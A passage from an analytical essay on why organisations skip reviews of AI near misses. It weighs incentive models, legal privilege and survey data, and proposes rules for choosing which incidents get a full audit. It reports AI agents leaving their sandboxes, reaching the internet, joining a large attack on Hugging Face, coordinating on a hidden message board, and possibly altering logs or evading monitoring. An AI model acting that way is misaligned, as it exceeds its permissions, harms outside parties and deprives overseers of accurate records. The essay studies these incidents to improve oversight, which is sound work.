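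They also had trouble seeing the effect of temperature, because some of the flights with damaged rings had been warm and some cool. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the flights without damage. Rings had suffered heat damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all four colder ones. An investigator who studies only the runs that went wrong can miss a cause that is obvious once the uneventful runs are included.

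Vaughan's account explains one disaster in detail but does not make the next one predictable. Engineers accept many anomalies that never cause an accident, and a programme that stopped for every anomaly would never fly. A more practical lesson is to record the original limit and the reason for it, and to judge each new exception against that limit. Otherwise, small exceptions can add up to a large one that nobody approved.

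### From aircraft to AI agents

The same arithmetic applies to AI developers. Near-miss discounting probably does too, because both students and NASA staff have shown it, and working with AI is unlikely to prevent it. It is harder to establish whether discounting influenced any particular decision. For instance, OpenAI has not explained why its on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June, so that decision cannot count as evidence of discounting.

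Near misses and accidents are less certain to share causes in AI than on railways. A railway's signals and drivers change slowly, but a developer may replace a model within months, and the new one may fail in ways the old one never did. Ten near misses by last spring's model are therefore weak evidence about this autumn's model. Faults in a model's surroundings last longer, because a network opening, an impossible test task or a badly written instruction can affect one model after another until somebody corrects it. OpenAI's agents got online through the same package service in May and in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. This fits the idea of a shared cause, but it is a single case chosen in hindsight.

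AI developers can also replay an agent's run many times after a near miss, whereas airlines cannot safely repeat a near-collision between real aircraft. Replays are imperfect, but they could give a rough estimate of how often the same situation ends in failure.

The number of events is a serious problem because agents that run thousands of tests will break many small rules. A developer that collected every case would soon accumulate minor reports, as hospitals do with falls. Air traffic controllers face frequent false alarms too. Investigators could hear a conflict alert in 18 of the controller's transmissions in the half hour before the Washington collision, and Homendy cites research estimating that 81–87% of such alerts are a nuisance. Macrae's advice to ask for specific kinds of event fits AI well. A developer might fully investigate every unauthorised connection to an outside system,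 but only a sample of cases where an agent cheated within its sandbox.

Researchers could test AI developers directly for near-miss discounting without much difficulty. They could give engineers the same account of an agent leaving its sandbox, with three different endings. The agent finds nothing of interest, an expired password happens to stop it from entering a hospital's network, or the password works. The engineers would then decide whether to pause the run and how much of the transcript to read. If they treated the expired-password ending like the uneventful one, they would make the same mistake as the people who praised the lucky mission manager.

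## Why organisations move on without a review

People who mistake luck for safety may see nothing to review. An organisation can also recognise a near miss but decide that reviewing it would cost too much. Nobody has measured how often either happens.

The closest figures come from IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite*. In September 2026 the research company Censuswide surveyed 3,221 executives for IBM at organisations in Europe and the Middle East with at least 1,000 employees. Eighty per cent said an AI-related incident had reached their board or top executives in the past year. Of those organisations, 40% changed an AI governance policy or framework in response.

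IBM published no figure for reviews, so it isn't clear how many of the other 60% moved on without one. As Market Business News points out, a company that did not change its policy may still have retrained staff or changed its software. It may also have investigated thoroughly and found that the policy was sound but someone had ignored it. A board can also adopt a new policy the day after an incident without anyone finding the cause.

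The survey also covers only incidents that reached senior leaders, and a team can close a near miss without telling them. The executives were describing their own organisations, and IBM sells AI technology and consulting. The survey shows that many large organisations report AI incidents to their leaders, but it can't show how many skip reviews.

### What a company gains and pays

Suppose a company has had a near miss and is considering a full review. If it cares only about its own finances, it will go ahead when:

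s × Δ × H > C + D

- H is the harm that a future accident would cause, in dollars.
- Δ is how much the review, and the repairs that follow it, would lower the probability of that accident.
- s is the share of the harm that the company itself would bear, for example through damages or lost customers.
- C is the cost of the review.
- D is what the company expects to lose because of what becomes known.

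In an invented example, an accident would cause $200 million of harm, 10% of it to the company, and a review would lower the accident's probability by two percentage points. The review would therefore reduce expected harm by $4 million, of which $0.4 million would be harm to the company and the rest harm to other people. But the review would cost the company $0.5 million, and its findings would cost another $1 million. The company would spend $1.5 million to save $0.4 million, so it declines.

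Even if the company were fully protected from the consequences of the review's findings, so that D fell to zero, it would pay $0.5 million to gain $0.4 million. To break even, it would also need a cheaper review or would have to bear at least 12.5% of the harm. With D at $1 million, that share would have to be at least 37.5%.

The model is crude. Nobody knows Δ before the review, and a manager who takes a lucky escape as proof of safety will estimate it as close to zero. Δ really is zero if the company never acts on its reviews. People within a company also have different interests, so a manager who would miss a launch date because of a review may resist it even if the shareholders would want it. Some companies care about avoiding harm to others even when that harm costs the company nothing, which has the same effect as a higher s.

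### Reports that lawyers would rather not have

The best evidence on D comes from companies that suffered cyberattacks. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others. In the United States, lawyers often run the response to a breach because their involvement can keep documents out of court. Attorney-client privilege protects communications that help a lawyer give legal advice, and work-product immunity protects material prepared in anticipation of a lawsuit.

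Neither protection is certain, so many lawyers prefer to have no report at all. None of the 23 lawyers interviewed always encouraged a final written report, and about half normally told investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in less than 5% of cases. Several lawyers changed their practice after a 2020 ruling involving the bank Capital One made them doubt they could keep such reports confidential. One said about three-quarters of his cases produced a written report before the ruling, and fewer than a quarter did afterwards.

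Recommendations worry lawyers even more than findings. One lawyer described a client that receives nine recommendations, adopts three, and then has another incident that one of the other six would have prevented. A claimant could use the list to argue that the client had been negligent.

These companies did investigate, so the evidence is more about missing reports than missing reviews. An investigation that leaves no document lowers D, but it also lowers Δ because fewer people learn from it. Many of the lawyers thought an oral briefing was enough. Investigators disagreed because the staff who hear the briefing may leave before the repairs are finished, and some advice is impractical to give aloud. One investigator mentioned a list of 7,000 network addresses that a client might need to block.

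The missing reports also distort what organisations can learn, because the most instructive failures may be the least documented. Lawyers were more willing to order a report when a company with strong security was breached anyway, and less willing when its security was extremely poor.

Reviewing a near miss can also create legal risk, because if an accident follows, the review could become evidence that the company knew about the danger. One lawyer nevertheless ordered full forensic reports only when an incident had affected nobody, reasoning that no outsider would then ever see them. Courts have mostly refused to protect security work that companies did before a breach. After its 2015 breach, the health insurer Premera Blue Cross could not shield its technology audits from the two previous years, because the court considered them normal business. A court could easily take the same view of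 a near-miss review done when nobody was threatening to sue.

*Preserving Privilege in Cyber Incident*, recent legal advice on JD Supra, warns that sharing a report widely, including with boards, regulators or insurers, undermines its legal privilege, and that reports heavy on technical findings and recommendations look like business documents. An audit that other teams could learn from would be widely shared and full of such findings and recommendations.

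Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews cannot establish how common these practices are. Their interviewees were also dealing with attacks by outsiders, and nobody has published a similar study of companies whose own AI agents misbehaved. OpenAI is a counterexample, since it published a long technical account of the July attack even though litigation was an obvious possibility, but the attack was already public by then.

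### Knowledge, scrutiny and deadlines

A review can also create a legal duty to report the incident. Under California's law, for example, a company may be able to avoid reporting by ending its investigation early. No AI company is publicly known to have done this, though some companies exploited the loophole for encrypted data in data-breach laws. OpenAI told the European AI Office about the July attack even though it was unclear whether it had to.

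A company that discloses what it found may also fare worse than one that keeps quiet. Arnold and Llerena expect that, while reporting is almost entirely voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. Three days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) described the pressure on the company to say more. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions the day before. Meta confirmed a breach and declined to elaborate, which gave outsiders much less to ask about. The comparison is imperfect because, as far as anyone knows, OpenAI's agents did far more damage. Anthropic also disclosed three break-ins when no victim had complained, so the prospect of scrutiny does not always keep companies silent.

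Reviews take time, and their findings may delay a product. When executives in IBM's September survey wanted to deploy AI faster than their governance was ready for, 56% said they pressed ahead within agreed risk limits, while 33% said they waited. Pressing ahead may be reasonable if the limits are sound, but the survey did not establish whether they were. Competition adds to the pressure to deploy. IBM's *Chief AI Officers See Where AI Creates Value* (2026) reports a later survey of more than 1,600 heads of AI, in which 71% believed their organisations risked falling behind competitors.

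These were mostly companies that use AI, not developers of the most capable models. The most direct evidence about those developers is the anonymously sourced account that OpenAI executives cited release dates when two employees raised warnings.

### Several owners, or none

When an agent fails, one company may have trained the model, another may have built the test, and a third may run the platform. Each can reasonably expect another to investigate. Participants at NIST's May workshop said that vendors may control the technical records and the means of fixing a fault, according to ExecutiveGov. A company that wants a review may therefore be unable to carry one out.

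Dividing the harm among companies makes this worse. In the invented example, suppose that the developer, the tester and the platform each bear 10% of the harm, and that the findings cost them nothing. A $0.5 million review would be worth $0.4 million to each company, so none would pay for it alone. If they split the cost equally, each would pay about $0.17 million, less than the review is worth to it.

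The surveys give some support to the idea that ownership is unclear. In a study of 2,000 technology executives published in June, IBM (2026) found that two-thirds were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. In the September survey, 98% of executives said their organisation had assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. But when they were asked who was responsible for harm from AI agents, the most common choice, the chief information or technology officer, made up only 17% of answers. IBM interprets this as a lack of clear consensus about accountability. The answers show that organisations choose different people, but each organisation might still know exactly who is responsible.

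Clear ownership does not guarantee a review. OpenAI was responsible for the model, the test and the package service involved in the 27 June alert, but its on-call staff let the test continue.

People within an organisation may avoid a review because they expect to be blamed. Wei and Heim warn that the prospect of fines can deter people from reporting to a regulator, and an employee may similarly hesitate to report to the manager who approved a test. The investigator who estimated that lawyers rarely want reports said this was because a report "would have to document all the screw ups".

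But staff sometimes want the mistakes in writing. Investigators told Schwarcz and colleagues that IT departments use forensic reports to get funding for security. In one case, a client's IT team was keen to make a particular change, so the investigators made it their top recommendation.

### Pressure in the other direction

Customers could demand reviews as a condition of doing business, but few seem to check much so far. Only 21% of the executives in IBM's September survey said they continuously monitored AI risk from other companies, and 13% said they required independent assurance or certification.

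Cybersecurity insurers pushed companies to involve lawyers early to reduce the risk of lawsuits, even though insurers pay for repeated failures and so ought to favour reviews. Lawyers who got much of their work from insurers were particularly likely to insist on no written report. Lawyers also routinely refused to give insurers written material about a breach, which made it harder for insurers to learn which safeguards work. An insurer of AI agents could make a written review a condition of cover, but it would have to accept that some reviews might help claimants.

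Regulators have a more direct influence on whether companies write reports. Some of the lawyers Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed ordered full reports for heavily regulated clients, to show the authorities that the client had responded properly. Similarly, if the European AI Office demands documents from an AI company that has nothing written down, the company may have to explain why.

Whistleblowers and outside researchers matter because they make silence riskier. Let q be the probability that the facts will emerge without a review, and P the extra cost if outsiders learn that the company ignored them. If a review would certainly make the facts known, the company now reviews when:

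s × Δ × H + q × P > C + (1 − q) × D

If q is 50% and P is $2 million, the company in the invented example gains $1.4 million from a review that costs $1 million, so it does the review. Legal protection for employees who speak up works partly by raising q. It helps even if nobody uses it, as long as managers think somebody might.

Reputation has a similar effect, but mainly once an event is public. OpenAI promised a technical report on the day Fortune described the demands for detail, and published one about a month later. It might have done so without the pressure. Nobody outside the company knew about the alert of 27 June, so no journalist or competitor could have demanded a report on it.

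### The pauses of 2026

Companies sometimes stop valuable work despite commercial pressure, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI quarantined the research model behind most of it and delayed the reinforcement-learning runs for its most advanced models. Axios reported in August that one part of this training had stopped for two weeks. Anthropic halted all its hacking tests on 23 July.

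The timing fits the model. By the time OpenAI delayed its training, the most embarrassing fact was already public, so a review would add less to D. Regulators and customers were also watching, so another accident would have harmed OpenAI more. Anthropic is the better counterexample because it stopped before any victim had complained. But OpenAI's disclosure had prompted Anthropic to search its records, and it had reason to think outsiders might start looking.

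An organisation can also stop work without finding out what went wrong. When OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, the leaders of the response still did not know about the agents' message board. A pause gives a company time for a review, but the company can use all of that time for repairs.

### Remedies and what they cost

Each reason for skipping a review has a plausible remedy, but none is free.

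| Reason for skipping a review | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A court could use the findings | Protect the analysis from use in lawsuits, but require companies to disclose specified facts | Injured people lose some evidence |
| Knowledge triggers a duty | Start the reporting period when staff observe a breach of limits, whatever they conclude about it | More reports of minor events |
| Disclosure attracts scrutiny | Require reports from every developer, and allow anonymised summaries for less urgent events | The public cannot compare companies |
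| A review could delay a release | Let someone outside the product team decide when work restarts | Delays after false alarms |
| Nobody clearly owns the failure | Agree in advance who leads the review, who keeps the records and how to share the bill | Harder negotiations, and small customers have little leverage |
| Staff fear blame | Send reports to a safety team, and do not punish honest mistakes | Some careless people escape punishment |

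The first remedy is close to what Schwarcz and colleagues propose. They would protect material from the response to a cyberattack whether or not a lawyer was involved, so companies would have less reason to let lawyers run the investigation. In return, companies would have to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. Claimants would lose access to some documents, but the loss is smaller than it seems because many of those documents are never written now. In 2022, Congress took a small step in this direction by passing a law that lets operators of critical infrastructure report cyber incidents to the federal government without giving up legal privilege. The industry's draft SAFE scheme offers AI companies no such protection.

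Companies can do something similar without a new law. JD Supra recommends giving legal memoranda only to people who need them and sending separate, unprotected updates to the business. Engineers could then get a plain account of the failure and repairs, while the lawyers keep their assessment of who might sue. A claimant could still obtain the engineers' account, so a company that wants it to be useful has to accept some legal risk.

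The remedies also depend on one another. If a company has a duty to report but no protection, its lawyers will limit the detail in its report. A protected company with no duty to report may share nothing, and in the invented example it would still not pay for the review. Changing both at once seems more promising than perfecting one of them.

### Which near misses deserve a full audit

Even a company with the right incentives could not audit every incident. The organisations in IBM's June study averaged 54 agent incidents (unintended or harmful events that a person had to correct) in a year. About 17%, or nine per organisation, were high severity.

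METR's inquiry at OpenAI gives a rough idea of how much work an audit takes. Its three investigators spent up to 18 person-days on site over six days, not counting the analysis and writing they did elsewhere. At that rate, nine audits a year would take 162 person-days, most of one investigator's working time, and 54 would take 972. Most incidents would need far less work than an attack by 700 agents, but METR's inquiry also left out the repairs, which a full audit should cover.

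IBM counted an incident as high severity if it took more than four hours to contain. This is a poor guide to which near misses to audit, because an agent that someone stops a minute before it deletes a hospital's records would count as minor. It is better to ask what the agent could have done and whether the same protection would work next time. Someone outside the team that ran the agent could apply these rules within a working day:

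1. Order a full audit if the agent could have caused serious harm outside the organisation and no safeguard that staff had already tested stood in the way.
2. Order one if the agent altered logs or evaded monitoring, because the evidence about its other actions may then be wrong.
3. Order one if the same kind of event happens again after a repair.
4. For any other breach that staff can't explain, write a short review in a day or less.
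5. Record everything else with a reason for closing it, group repeated events together, and later recheck some of them at random.

The rules deliberately exclude how much of the harm the company would bear and how embarrassing the findings might be, because those are the reasons it might wrongly decline an audit. They would have required a full audit of the 27 June alert, because no tested barrier is known to have stood between the agents and outside systems. The UK AI Security Institute's July runs would also qualify, because a volunteer outside the institute had refused the malicious code. An agent that copied an answer inside a sealed sandbox would fall under the fifth rule, unless staff could not explain how it got the answer.

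For the short reviews, Arnold and Llerena relay questions from the researcher Stephen Casper. How hard was it for the agent to get past its limits? Did the instructions or incentives push it to do so? How did its safeguards differ from those of the public product? How much effort did it take to stop the agent? If nobody can answer these within a day, the event probably needs a full audit.

The first rule will sometimes be hard to apply, because people will disagree about what an agent could have done. Two reviewers could judge this separately, with a full audit if either thinks it necessary. This would produce some unnecessary audits, and the company could drop a type of event from the list once it understood the cause and had tested the repair.

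The random rechecks need to cover enough matters to find mistakes. Suppose a company closes 40 matters in a year without an audit and is wrong about four of them. If it rechecks two at random, it has about a 19% chance of picking at least one of the four. With ten the chance is about 70%, and with 20 it is about 95%. A small organisation should therefore recheck a quarter or half of its closed matters, while a developer with thousands can recheck a much smaller share. If a company keeps finding mistakes, it should lower its threshold for a full audit.
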